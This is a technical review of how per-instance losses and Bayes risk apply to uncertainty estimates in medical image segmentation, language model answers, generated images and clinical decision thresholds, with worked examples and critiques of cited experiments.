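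Borges and colleagues argue that Dice is suitable only for images that contain a lesion, and that detecting whether a lesion is present is a separate task. They therefore removed the normal scans from the breast ultrasound dataset, reducing it from 780 images to 647. As a result, their breast tumour experiment doesn't measure how the SDC would perform on healthy patients in a screening clinic.

They also say they know of no published Dice evaluation that includes images without a lesion, but Monteiro and colleagues had reported one. In their data on lung nodules, about 40 per cent of the annotations were blank, partly because radiologists disagreed. One version of their model had an average Dice of 43.6 per cent over all annotations and 68.5 per cent over those that weren't blank.

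### Scores pooled across images

Some evaluations avoid the problem of blank masks by summing pixel counts across all scans before calculating Dice. According to *Improving the U-Net Configuration for Automated Delineation of Head and Neck Cancer* (2025), a competition on head and neck tumours did this for its 50 test patients because Dice for a single scan is uninformative when the scan contains no tumour.

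Pooling brings back the original difficulty with F1. It also gives large lesions more weight, as Wang and Dai point out. Suppose a model outlines a 1,000-pixel tumour perfectly in one patient and completely misses a 10-pixel tumour in another. The pooled Dice is 2,000/2,010 = 0.995, while the average of the two patients' scores is 0.5. The SDC estimates the score for each patient, so the results of Borges and colleagues don't apply to the pooled score.

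## Experiments on text that use reference answers

Dice compares two masks pixel by pixel, but two correct answers to a question may share almost no words. Researchers therefore score free text by its dissimilarity to a hypothetical correct answer, as with the pulse traces earlier. They estimate the belief by asking the model the same question many times. These experiments use datasets with reference answers, so we can check the estimated loss against the output's actual dissimilarity to the reference answer.

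### From sampled answers to a risk

Suppose the model gives M answers, z₁ to z_M, and d measures dissimilarity. The conditional risk of delivering the answer a is then approximately

R(a) ≈ (1/M) Σ d(a, z_i), summed over the M answers

*Minimum Bayes risk decoding* returns the candidate with the lowest expected loss. The method began in machine translation. Daheim, Meister and colleagues explain in *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) that a model's distribution over texts may be good overall even when individual samples are poor.

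*Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann, 2026) uses the question "Which oceans border the USA?" as an example. Suppose a model gives the three answers below, and d counts the oceans that appear in only one of the two answers being compared.

| Candidate | Distance to "Pacific" | Distance to "Pacific and Atlantic" | Distance to "Atlantic and Arctic" | Risk |
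|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacific | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1.33 |
| Pacific and Atlantic | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Atlantic and Arctic | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1.67 |

The system should deliver "Pacific and Atlantic", which has a risk of 1. This matches Tomov and colleagues' reference answer, so the measured loss would be 0. But Alaska also has a coast on the Arctic Ocean, so the true loss is 1. Mistakes in reference answers cause errors in the measured loss.

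The risks depend heavily on the choice of d. If d were 1 for any difference in wording, all three answers would have a risk of 2/3. For longer texts, almost every sample is unique, so every candidate would look equally bad. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs through Minimum Bayes Risk* that a common confidence score implies this loss. The score is one minus the probability the model assigns to the delivered text, so it treats two phrasings of the same answer as different outcomes.

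Another popular score, semantic entropy, groups replies that logically imply one another and computes the entropy of the groups. Wang and Holmes describe a case where it fails. A model may be certain of its answer but support it with different facts each time. Few of the replies then imply one another, so semantic entropy is high despite the model's certainty. A dissimilarity that compares only the answers would be close to zero.

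Semantic entropy is also a score for the question, not for any one reply. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, distinguish scores for a question from scores for a question and answer together. In the example, a user who received "Atlantic and Arctic" needs the risk of that answer, 1.67, which no score for the question alone can provide.

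### Calibration in question answering

Wang and Holmes seem to have given the first full account of this approach for language models. They tested it on 1,000 questions from each of five question-answering datasets. Another model, GPT-4o mini, rated how consistent two answers were. The system returned one random answer, and they estimated its risk from ten samples. They then measured the calibration error of these estimates.

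The experiments compared the estimate from repeated sampling with two ways of asking the model about its own confidence. One asks for the probability that the answer is right, and the other asks whether the answer is true and uses the probability the model assigns to "true". Repeated sampling generally had the lowest calibration error, except on TruthfulQA, a dataset of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. A model that has learned a falsehood may repeat it in every sample.

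This comparison somewhat favours sampling, because only the sampling estimate uses the ratings that also define the actual loss. Wang and Holmes acknowledge this, but argue that being able to use different losses is an advantage of the method. All the measures could be overconfident when they indicated low uncertainty, which is when a user would be most inclined to trust an answer.

Wang and Holmes also looked at instruction tuning, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. An earlier study had found that it raised the calibration error of token probabilities by 0.1 to 0.2 (tokens are words or pieces of words). When Wang and Holmes measured the content of answers instead, the calibration of Llama 3.1 70B worsened much less, again except on TruthfulQA.

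The test used versions of GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5, all from 2024 and since superseded. Its calibration figures are therefore weak evidence about current models, although anyone could repeat the test on those models.

In a second experiment, Wang and Holmes asked when a model would benefit from more example translations. The models translated English sentences into Tamil and Kurdish with four examples in the prompt, and could receive 128 for selected sentences. To estimate the benefit, the model translated four paraphrases of the sentence and added them to the prompt as if they were real examples. Wang and Holmes used the fall in its estimated risk to measure reducible uncertainty.

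With the GPT models, giving the extra examples to the sentences with the most reducible uncertainty always beat choosing sentences at random. Choosing by total risk did not always beat random choice, because some of the variation between translations comes from wording differences that more examples can't remove. The gains were smaller for Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose calibration error averaged 0.30, compared with 0.08 for GPT-4o.

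### Turning text into a structure

Just as a loss can apply only to the heart rate in a pulse trace, it can apply only to the part of a text that the user needs. Tomov and colleagues convert each sampled reply into a label, a list or another structure before they compute the risk. This often gives a simple formula for the best answer, which need not be one of the samples. They tested five structures:

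| Structure | Loss | Best answer | Per-instance Bayes risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single label | 1 if the labels differ | The most common label | 1 minus its share of the samples |
| Set of answers | Number of items in only one of the two sets | Every item in at least half the samples | Sum over items of the smaller of p and 1 − p |
| Graph of facts | Number of relations in only one of the two graphs | Every relation in at least half the samples | The same sum, over relations |
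| Embedding | 1 minus cosine similarity | The average direction | 1 minus the length of the average vector |
| Probability vector | Kullback–Leibler divergence | The average vector | Entropy of the average minus the average entropy |

Here p is the share of samples that contain the item or relation. A relation is a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France". An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning.

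Suppose three replies to the ocean question are "Pacific and Atlantic", "Pacific and Arctic" and "Atlantic and Arctic". Each ocean appears in two of the three replies, so the answer that lists all three oceans has the lowest risk, at 1, compared with 1.33 for each original reply. This combined answer is also correct, although the model never gave it.

The main experiments drew 20 samples per prompt from four open models, two sizes each of Gemma 3 and Qwen3. The tasks were trivia questions, questions with several answers, news summaries, translation from Finnish, and questions with known probabilities for the answers. On questions with several answers, the combined answers from the smaller Gemma model had an average error of 0.73, relative to the size of the correct set. The average was 0.84 for the best single sample and 0.89 for *beam search*, which looks for a highly probable text. The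 improvement was largest when the samples varied most. There was no gain on trivia questions, where the best answer is the most common one.

Tomov and colleagues then tested whether the Bayes risk could identify poor answers. They withheld up to half of the answers and computed the *prediction rejection ratio*, which compares the resulting improvement with the improvement from a perfect ranking. The ratio is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. The table gives averages over the four models.

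| Structure | Bayes risk | Semantic entropy | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single label | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Set of answers | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Graph of facts | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Embedding | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Probability vector | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

The Bayes risk had the best average rank across models on every structure except the single label, which most of the other methods were designed for.

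For summaries, Tomov and colleagues print identical ratios for their combined answers and for the answers from beam search, so one of these tables must be a copying error. They also report how often each method puts two outputs in the right order. On this measure, Bayes risk averages 0.71 for summaries from beam search but only 0.57 for the combined ones, where 0.5 is chance. Bayes risk therefore gives readers of a combined summary a much weaker warning than the ratios suggest.

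The advantage of the Bayes risk also depended on using the same loss to compute the risk and to judge the outputs. For summaries, the risk was computed by counting relations that differed. When the summaries were judged by F1 instead, the average ratio for the Bayes risk fell to 0.26, while another method reached 0.32. On a larger model, Qwen2.5 72B, the Bayes risk still led for sets and summaries but not for translation, where it scored 0.10 and semantic entropy scored 0.17.

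### F1 for a set of answers

A question with several answers can have its own F1, just as an image can have its own Dice, with list items in place of pixels and one minus F1 as the loss. No simple formula gives the best set, so Tomov and colleagues use the algorithm of Waegeman and colleagues and estimate the risk from the samples. (Their appendix mistakenly describes F1 as the geometric mean of precision and recall.)

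Changing from the count of differences to F1 can reverse the decision. Suppose the three replies are "Pacific", "Atlantic" and "Indian". Each ocean appears in fewer than half of them, so the best answer under the count of differences is an empty list, with a risk of 1. Tomov and colleagues use this example to show how a system can abstain. Under F1, an empty list scores 0 against every reply, while the expected score is 0.33 for naming one ocean, 0.44 for two and 0.50 for all three. The best answer under F1 is therefore to name all three oceans, even though each appears in only one reply.

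F1 had the same tendency with an uninformative classifier, where the best policy was to flag everyone. F1 is therefore a poor loss for a system meant to leave out doubtful answers. If F1 is the right loss, the experiments support the per-instance version. The risk averaged a rejection ratio of 0.75, against 0.68 for the next best method. The answers barely improved. The smaller Gemma model's average F1 rose from 0.570 for the best sample to 0.576.

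### High risk, low risk and consistent mistakes

Tomov and colleagues prove that the Bayes risk can't exceed the average distance between the model's samples and the true answer. Write z\* for the true answer. The Bayes risk is the minimum of R over all possible answers, and z\* is one of them, so

min R(a) ≤ R(z\*) = (1/M) Σ d(z\*, z_i)

Suppose a model answers a question 20 times and its most common answer appears 8 times. The Bayes risk is then 1 − 8/20 = 0.6. If the question has a single correct answer, at least 12 of the 20 answers must be wrong, even if we don't know which answer is correct.

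A low Bayes risk shows only that a model is consistent, so its replies may still be wrong. If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia in 19 replies and Canberra in one, the Bayes risk is 0.05, but 95 per cent of the replies are wrong. Tomov and colleagues describe such a model as "confidently wrong". This problem would explain the overconfidence that Wang and Holmes found at low uncertainty.

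Even a high risk doesn't prove that the delivered answer is wrong, because the bound concerns the average sample. For example, the combined answer with all three oceans had a risk of 1 and was exactly right. The proof also requires the minimum to be taken over all possible answers. If the system can deliver only one of its samples, the lowest risk in that example is 1.33, which is higher than the samples' average error of 1. The bound therefore doesn't apply to ordinary minimum Bayes risk decoding.

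Each question must also have one correct answer. If someone asks for the name of a French city, 20 replies could all be different and correct, yet the risk would be 0.95. Tomov and colleagues handle ambiguous questions by asking the model for a probability for each possible answer, so that the single correct outcome is the true probability vector.

Small samples also make the estimated risk uncertain. A model that gives its usual answer 90 per cent of the time has a 12 per cent chance of giving it 20 times in a row, which would make the estimated risk zero.

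Using several models can expose some mistakes that a single model makes consistently. Daheim, Meister and colleagues average the expected loss over several plausible versions of a model and find that this average helps decide when to abstain. The benefit was larger when the models' predictions were more diverse. Mistakes that all the models share would still go undetected, like the one the five networks made on the kidney scan.

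### Adding token probabilities

Sampling treats the model as a black box, although an open model also gives the probability of each token it writes. Vashurin and colleagues combine the two in a method called CoCoA. If s(a, z_i) is the similarity between the delivered answer and a sample, from 0 to 1, and u(a) is a measure of how improbable the model found its own text, the score is

U(a) = u(a) × (1/M) Σ [1 − s(a, z_i)]

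They tested it on small models from the Llama, Mistral and Falcon families without instruction tuning. These are the prediction rejection ratios for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Score | Question answering | Translation | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissimilarity to samples | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Improbability of the text | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| CoCoA (product of the two) | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.38 |

Some version of CoCoA came first for every combination of model and task. Multiplying the two parts worked better than adding them. Vashurin and colleagues also trained a small network to use the language model's internal state to predict the dissimilarity. The network needed no labelled answers, avoided repeated sampling once trained, and was nearly as accurate.

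The derivation of CoCoA as a Bayes risk includes u(a) in the loss, which makes the loss hard to interpret. If a reply recommends the wrong dose, the harm to the patient is the same whether the model gave that text a probability of 0.9 or 0.1. But if u(a) is one minus the probability, the loss is nine times larger at 0.1 than at 0.9. CoCoA is therefore better understood as a useful way to rank answers than as an estimate of their cost, and a user couldn't compare a CoCoA score with the cost of withholding an answer.

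Tomov and colleagues tested a version of CoCoA. For sets of answers, its average ratio was 0.58, against 0.78 for their measure. On trivia questions, CoCoA had a lower rejection ratio than their measure, 0.55 against 0.60, but it put two answers in the right order more often, 79 per cent of the time against 75. The models' token probabilities may therefore contain information about single answers that is not in 20 samples.

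### Scores and strategies as the unknown

A hypothetical correct text is an odd outcome for a task with many good solutions. Daheim and Gurevych (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity*, choose a smaller unknown. When a model writes a review of a research paper, the unknown ω is the score the paper should receive. When it replies to a pupil, ω is the teaching strategy to follow. Another model rates how good each text would be for each ω, and the system delivers the text with the highest expected rating:

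Σ p(ω) u(a, ω), summed over the possible values of ω

Suppose there is a 0.7 probability that asking a probing question is the right strategy and a 0.3 probability that giving the pupil the answer is. One reply is rated 5 if the first strategy is right and 2 if the second is, and another reply is rated 3 and 4. Their expected ratings are 4.1 and 3.3, so the system delivers the first reply. A cautious rule based only on each reply's worst rating would deliver the second.

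Daheim and Gurevych tested both rules by choosing among 32 tutoring replies or 64 reviews and scoring the choices with separate models. Maximising the expected rating raised the average tutoring score from 0.858 for a random reply to 0.892, while the cautious rule lowered it to 0.809. The cautious rule kept every strategy that a statistical test couldn't rule out. More than half the time, these included giving a generic reply or telling the pupil the solution, and the rule then favoured replies that suited those strategies.

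For reviews, maximising the expected rating improved the scores of all three models tested. With Mistral Small 3.2, for example, the average score for useful, actionable advice on one dataset rose from 1.92 to 2.26 on a scale from 1 to 4. Daheim and Gurevych suspect that this quality improved most because it came first in the rating model's instructions.

It's less clear that the belief about the paper's score contributed much. The model predicting these scores was right for only about a third of papers. Using scores based on human reviews raised accuracy to 59 per cent on one dataset, but the generated reviews didn't improve significantly. Most of the benefit may have come from having another model pick a good review out of 64. The experiment also tested only the choice of a text, so it doesn't show whether users can take a low expected rating as a sign of a bad one.

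### Similarity as a stand-in for harm

Reference answers show how much an output differs from a correct one, but users care about what happens when they act on the output. "Take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" are almost the same text, so a general similarity measure may rate them as close. Vashurin and colleagues warn that such measures can miss subtle errors in tasks that require precise reasoning. In creative writing, by contrast, good answers normally differ a lot from each other.

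The range of acceptable answers also affects whether an average is meaningful. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2025) observes that minimum Bayes risk methods had mostly succeeded on tasks with a limited range of plausible outputs, and proposes adaptations for open-ended tasks. *Reducing Hallucination in Enterprise AI Workflows via Hybrid Utility Minimum Bayes Risk* (2026) applies minimum Bayes risk methods to business tasks that have no reference answers. It treats the generated candidates as independent samples from an approximation of the true distribution of valid responses, and a user can't easily check that assumption without references.

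If another model rates the similarity, its errors become part of the loss. Wang and Holmes used the same rating model to estimate the risk and to measure the actual loss, so an error in its ratings could affect both and the calibration could still look good. They report that the model's ratings agreed with human judgment, which reduces this concern but doesn't show how the ratings relate to consequences. Daheim and Gurevych used different models for choosing and judging, which is a better test. They acknowledge that they have no field study of authors or pupils.

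The translation results of Tomov and colleagues show that a gain can be limited to the chosen measure. For the smaller Gemma model, the average embedding was closer to the reference than the embedding of the beam-search translation was (0.124 versus 0.131). But an average embedding is not text, so they had to use the sampled translation nearest to it. On COMET, a separate measure of translation quality, that translation scored 0.848, the same as beam search.

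The objection is weaker when the structure contains what the user will act on. Omitting an item from a list of drug interactions is a specific mistake whose consequences a doctor can assess, so different mistakes can be given different costs. Suppose 3 of 20 sampled lists include a certain drug. With equal costs, the best list leaves it out, because its share is below one half. If missing a real interaction is ten times as bad as listing a false one, the threshold falls to 1/11, as it did for the screening clinic, and the list should include the drug.

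The method of Tomov and colleagues allows a loss that weights omissions and false additions differently, although their experiments on sets weighted them equally. Unequal weights would make the lower bound harder to interpret, because R(z\*) is computed as if the true answer were the delivered one, which swaps omissions with false additions.

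## Experiments on generated images and signals with no reference

We can compute the loss on an output after the fact if we have an expert's mask or a reference answer, but many generated images have neither. A picture of a dog made from random noise has no correct version, even in principle. A mammogram redrawn in the style of another hospital's scanner does have one, the image that scanner would have taken, but nobody took it. When there is also no downstream classifier, researchers usually use a score for a whole set of images or a measure of how much a model's outputs vary, neither of which is a loss on a single image.

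### The Fréchet Inception Distance

The most common score for a set is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced. A network trained to recognise objects, Inception-v3, turns each image into a list of numbers called features. Let m and C be the mean and covariance of these features over the generated images, and m_w and C_w the same for real images. Then

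FID = ‖m − m_w‖² + Tr(C + C_w − 2(C C_w)^½)

A lower Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is better. Heusel and colleagues computed it from 50,000 generated images and showed that it rises steadily with the amount of noise, blur or other distortion added to photographs of faces.

With a single feature, the formula reduces to (m − m_w)² + (s − s_w)², where s and s_w are the standard deviations. As with F1, the effect of one output depends on all the others. Suppose the real images have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Two generated images with values of −1 and 1 have an FID of 0, and adding a third with a value of 1 raises it to 0.11. If the first two were both −1, the FID would be 2, and adding the same third image would lower it to 0.11.

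We could make the formula score a single image by setting the image's covariance to zero. The score would be the image's squared distance from the average real image, plus a constant, so an unusual image would score badly even if it were accurate.

FID can also get worse while individual images get better. Lee and Kim (2026) examined this with the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*. Using 50 processing steps instead of 15 improved the average rating from ImageReward, which scores each image separately, but raised the FID against a collection of everyday photographs. The real photographs were more cluttered, and about two thirds of the increase came from a shift towards simpler pictures with a single subject, which does no harm to someone who wants one good picture.

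FID has a more serious problem with translated images, because it does not depend on which output came from which input. If a hospital's software swapped all the translated mammograms between patients, the FID would not change. *UVCGAN v2* (2023) calls this correspondence between input and output *faithfulness*, as opposed to realism, and reports that there is no widely accepted way to measure it.

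A set score has its own uncertainty, which is easy to confuse with uncertainty about a single image. Morales, Jurie and Fadili (2025), in *Towards Uncertainty Quantification in Generative Model Learning*, trained 30 copies of each of several small diffusion models on artificial data, changing only the random starting values. The quality of the learned distribution varied between copies, most for the smallest and largest networks. Measuring this variation helps in choosing a network, but it doesn't show whether a particular output can be trusted.

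### Adding noise to test an uncertainty score

Bench, Ahmed and Thomas (2025), in *Trustworthy image-to-image translation*, tried to use FID to check the uncertainty of translated images. Their models redrew small patches of mammograms in the style of another dataset, to give cancer detectors more varied training data. The training was unpaired, meaning that no tissue appeared in both styles.

They ran one model, a cycleGAN, 25 times on each input with random parts of the network switched off. They trained five copies of the other, a diffusion model called SynDiff. They measured the uncertainty of an output as the standard deviation of each pixel across the runs or copies, averaged over the image.

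The study tested calibration by grouping the outputs by noise level. For each task, it added increasing amounts of noise to the same 3,500 inputs, then calculated one FID and one average uncertainty for each level. A calibration test would normally sort the images by uncertainty and compare the error in each bin. Here FID had to stand in for the error, and it needs so many images per bin that the usual test would have required tens of thousands of images.

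On the noisy inputs, FID mostly rose with the amount of noise, and average uncertainty rose with FID. The results on clean inputs didn't always fit this pattern. When the cycleGAN turned photographs of shoes into sketches, adding a little noise improved the FID dramatically, probably because the model tended to add false features to blank areas and the noise filled those areas. Average uncertainty was high for the clean photographs, as it should have been. But in one mammogram task, some noisy inputs had a lower average uncertainty than the clean ones despite a worse FID.

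Bench and colleagues also show a patch from that task in which the cycleGAN drew a clear semicircle that wasn't in the original. The uncertainty was high at that spot, which is encouraging, but it is only one example. The same task had the highest average structural similarity between inputs and outputs, 0.98 out of 1, so a high average doesn't rule out an invented feature.

The main weakness is that comparing noise levels doesn't test whether the score separates good images from misleading ones at the same level. Suppose 100 clean inputs produce 10 misleading images, each with an uncertainty of 0.01, and 90 good ones, each with 0.11. With noise, 50 images are misleading, each with an uncertainty of 0.15, and the other 50 have 0.25. Average uncertainty rises from 0.10 to 0.20 as the images get worse, so the score passes the test. Yet at each noise level the misleading images have the lower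 uncertainty, so a user who discarded the most uncertain images would lose the good ones first.

Bench and colleagues acknowledge that they had few data points and that their results might not carry over to new images. They don't state a loss. The obvious decision is whether to add a translated image to the training data, and the loss would be the resulting change in the cancer detector's errors. They say that training the detector is the most direct test but may take too many resources to repeat for every version of a translation model.

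### Translating there and back

*Towards Reliable AI-Based Histological Staining* (2026) uses a stand-in for error that can be computed for every image. One model redraws a tissue sample as it would look with a different stain, and a second model translates the result back. The difference from the original is the *cycle-reconstruction error*. With this measure, the study could sort image tiles into ten equal bins by predicted uncertainty, which the mammogram study couldn't do.

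Cycle-reconstruction error can miss serious mistakes, as the paper warns. Suppose the new stain should turn certain fibres red. If both models leave them unchanged, the round trip reproduces the original perfectly, but a pathologist looking for red fibres will find none. Conversely, a correct translation will have a large cycle-reconstruction error if the return model is poor. The paper therefore describes its results only as calibration with respect to cycle-reconstruction error. This error doesn't account for the pathologist's choice, which would be whether to rely on the tile or stain a real section, or for the loss, which would depend on how a missing fibre affects the diagnosis.

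### A likelihood correction for diffusion models

Another idea is to use an image's probability under the model as a per-instance proxy. Bench cites *On Calibrating Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Pang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) as a source of such a proxy, but the correction proposed in that paper applies to a whole model.

A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in steps. At each step, a network estimates the *score*, the direction in which the image should change to become more probable. Pang and colleagues show that the true scores average to zero at every noise level, under mild conditions. A trained network's estimates usually don't, so they subtract the average:

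corrected score = s(x, t) − E[s(x, t)]

Here x is the noisy image, t is the noise level, and the average is over images. The correction reduces the network's average squared error and raises a lower bound on the likelihood of the data. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it lowered FID from 3.89 to 3.32 with one 20-step procedure, but it worsened FID from 24 to 54 when the same procedure was cut to 10 steps.

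The subtracted term is the same for every image at a given noise level, so subtracting it improves the estimates but doesn't show which one is least accurate. The method also depends on a property of diffusion processes, so it doesn't apply to a GAN, which produces its output in one pass and never estimates these scores.

Even an exact likelihood for each image would have limited use here. Log loss measures how well a reported distribution predicted an outcome that was later observed. For a generated image, no outcome has been observed yet, so a high likelihood shows only that the image is typical of the model's output.

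### Discarding the most uncertain images

The more recent *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (Jazbec, Wong-Toi and colleagues, 2025) does give each generated image its own score. The method generates an image, then repeats the process from the same starting noise with five slightly altered versions of the model. It converts the images into features that represent their content and measures how widely the features spread. Comparing pixels directly worked badly because the score then depended mostly on how cluttered the background was.

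They generated 12,000 images and kept the 10,000 with the lowest uncertainty. The table gives the results for one of their two models, alongside a *realism score*, which measures how close each image is to real ones without using uncertainty.

| How they chose the 10,000 | FID | Images outside the range of real ones | Real images within the range of generated ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 9.46 | 39.1% | 73.8% |
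| Lowest uncertainty | 7.89 | 35.9% | 71.9% |
| Highest realism score | 8.24 | 29.7% | 69.1% |

The third column is more useful here. Once the collection of real images and the region of feature space they cover are fixed, each generated image is either inside that region or outside it. The column therefore amounts to an average of losses on single images, with a loss of 1 for an image outside the region. Jazbec and colleagues report it as *precision*, the share inside, and don't present it as a decision cost. By this loss, the uncertainty score helps, but the realism score helps about three times as much. That comparison is a little unfair, since the realism score measures nearly the same thing as the loss.

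The action is to keep or discard an image. The experiment always discards 2,000 images, so it doesn't need to specify the loss from discarding one. The uncertainty score measures spread, which is related to one possible loss, but it doesn't estimate the probability that an image falls outside the region.

Lao Beyer and Karaman (2026), in *Flow Matching with Uncertainty Quantification and Guidance*, obtained similar results with flow matching, a relative of diffusion. Their network predicts the direction in which to move each part of the image and how uncertain that direction is, and they add up the uncertainty as the image is generated. They generated 100,000 images for each dataset and removed the most uncertain 10 to 50 per cent. A larger share of the remaining images fell within the range of real ones, but they covered less of the variety of real images. FID improved on ImageNet, a large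 collection of photographs, and got worse on CIFAR-10, where it was already low. Anyone judging the filter by FID would therefore keep it for ImageNet and drop it for CIFAR-10, although it increased realism on both.

Their uncertainty also tended to be higher for images further from real data, with a rank correlation of 0.44 for the larger ImageNet pictures. But the correlation with *rarity* was almost as high, at 0.42, and that calculation left out images beyond the range of real ones. The filter therefore tends to remove plausible images because they are unusual. This could matter a great deal for medical images, which are often unusual because they show disease, though it may not matter to someone who wants an attractive picture.

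### Judging an image by a task

Medical physicists have long started from a decision when assessing images. In their textbook *Foundations of Image Science* (2004), Harrison Barrett and Kyle Myers define an image's quality by how well a specified observer can perform a specified task with it, such as finding a lesion or measuring its size. Its resemblance to a perfect image matters only so far as it affects the task. The distinction between impactful and benign hallucinations follows the same principle.

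For a yes-or-no task, the best possible observer computes a likelihood ratio Λ, the probability of the image if a lesion is present divided by its probability if there is none. Let π be the share of patients with a lesion. The rule that minimises expected loss is to report a lesion when

Λ > (1 − π) × cost of a false alarm / (π × cost of a miss)

With π = 0.05 and the screening clinic's costs of 1 and 10, the likelihood-ratio threshold is 1.9. An image with a ratio of 4 has a 0.17 probability of showing a lesion, so the observer reports one, and the per-instance Bayes risk is 0.83. This full decision cost for one image can be computed without a correct version of the image.

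It does need an *ideal observer*, one that knows both probabilities exactly. This observer already uses all the information in the raw measurement, so a denoiser that works from that measurement alone can't improve its decisions. A human reader may still benefit from denoising, because people can't take full account of noise.

A simpler substitute, the *Hotelling observer*, is the best observer that uses only a weighted sum of the pixel values. Suppose a lesion raises one measurement by 2 units and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The signal-to-noise ratio is 2, which gives an AUC of 0.92 if the noise is normally distributed. If a denoiser halves the noise but also shrinks the lesion's contrast from 2 to 0.6, the ratio falls to 1.2 and the AUC to 0.80. The lesion is then harder to detect, even though the squared error over the healthy part of the image has dropped by three quarters.

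AUC figures like these describe an imaging system rather than a single image, because AUC is an average over many patients. To calculate it, researchers also have to know which patients have lesions, either from biopsies or because they inserted artificial lesions. To score one image, they need the observer's probability that it shows a lesion. If the observer is a computer program, it is a downstream classifier. If the observer is a radiologist, researchers have to measure how radiologists perform with such images. A mathematical observer is useful only if its results track those of radiologists.

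Conformal prediction can give an error bound for a measurement. Suppose a hospital uses reconstructed scans of tumours with known diameters to set a margin of 3 mm, with 90 per cent coverage. It can then apply that margin to a new scan without a reference, although it needed references for the earlier ones. Jazbec and colleagues note that conformal methods for diffusion models mostly address problems such as deblurring, where a true image exists, and can't be applied directly to images generated from scratch.

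The margin is the same for every scan, so we can't use it alone to rank them, but it becomes informative when combined with a treatment rule. If surgeons operate on tumours above 20 mm, a measurement of 25 mm gives a range of 22 to 28, and the decision is the same throughout. A measurement of 21 mm gives 18 to 24, which crosses the threshold, so a repeat scan might be worthwhile. That depends on how bad an unnecessary operation is compared with a missed tumour and a second scan, and we can't learn that from the images.

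## Studies that obtain the costs from people and their decisions

Researchers have to get the costs of errors from people, either by asking them or by inferring the costs from their decisions, because no image can show how much worse a missed tumour is than an unnecessary operation.

### Valuing the consequences

Gutmann shows how to build a loss table from separate estimates, using the example of a 70-year-old man who may have mild cognitive impairment. Gutmann assumes that the harm from leaving the impairment unmanaged for a year (H) is 14/365, or 0.038, quality-adjusted life years, that the share of that harm that training and a healthier life would prevent (e) is 0.25, and that the burden of taking part (c) is 0.002 quality-adjusted life years, or about 18 hours.

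| Action | He has the impairment | He doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Take action | c + (1 − e)H = 0.0305 | c = 0.002 |
| Do nothing | H = 0.038 | 0 |

If p is the probability of impairment, taking action has the lower expected loss when c + p(1 − e)H < pH, which simplifies to

p > c / (eH) ≈ 0.21

The online test changed the best action because it raised the man's probability from 0.11, below this threshold, to 0.67, above it.

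If he is impaired, the harm (1 − e)H occurs whatever he does. Subtracting it from both entries in that column gives the same kind of table as for the pulse trace. The loss from taking action is then always c, and the loss from doing nothing when he is impaired is eH, which is 4.8 times c.

The inputs are all assumptions. The assumed burden of 18 hours may be too low for four months of training sessions, but after the test, doing nothing would be the better choice only if the burden exceeded 56 hours. The decision before the test is more sensitive to the assumptions. If the programme prevented half the harm instead of a quarter, the threshold would fall to 0.10, and the man should start the programme without taking the test.

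### From a treatment threshold to a cost ratio

Valuing every consequence is a lot of work. A doctor may find it easier to say how probable a disease must be before they would treat it, and Vickers and Elkin built *decision curve analysis* on this idea in 2006. Let P be the gain from treating an ill person and L the loss from treating a healthy one. As *Decision curve analysis revisited* explains, treatment is worthwhile when pP > (1 − p)L, so the threshold t satisfies

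t / (1 − t) = L / P

A doctor who would treat once the probability of illness reaches 0.10 implies that the gain from treating an ill patient is nine times the loss from treating a healthy one.

The method then scores a model by its *net benefit*. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* gives a formula that amounts to

net benefit = (TP − FP × t / (1 − t)) / number of people

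Suppose that, at a threshold of 0.10, a classifier flags 60 of 1,000 people and 40 of them are ill. Its net benefit is (40 − 20/9)/1,000 = 0.038. If 50 people are ill in total, treating everyone has a net benefit of −0.056 and treating nobody has a net benefit of 0, so the classifier is worth using. Unlike with F1, each person adds a fixed amount to the total when the threshold is fixed, so net benefit corresponds to a loss on single instances.

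Thresholds vary between doctors and between patients, so researchers usually plot net benefit over a range of thresholds. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* uses thresholds from 5 to 20 per cent. Its researchers reasoned that the threshold should be above the usual bleeding rate of 0.8 to 3.5 per cent, but below the point where not intervening would be unreasonable. These thresholds imply ratios of P to L from 19 down to 4, so even a range that looks narrow can contain quite different values.

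### Asking people to choose

Many people can't state a cost ratio with confidence. Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, asked ten people to choose between pairs of cancer classifiers. A chart showed how many patients out of 100 each classifier labelled correctly and incorrectly. Each answer narrowed the range of possible costs and determined the next pair. All ten thought a missed cancer was worse than a false alarm, but none could say with full confidence how much worse.

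Their choices implied ratios from 1.8 to 31, with six of the ten people at 6 or 7. The highest ratios are imprecise because the search stopped while anything from about 20 to 63 was still possible. The inferred costs correctly predicted at least 87 per cent of later choices for nine people and 73 per cent for the tenth. Ali and colleagues point out that they had no simpler method for comparison, so it's hard to know how good that accuracy is. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (2018), which introduced the approach, also extends it to metrics that are ratios, such as F1.

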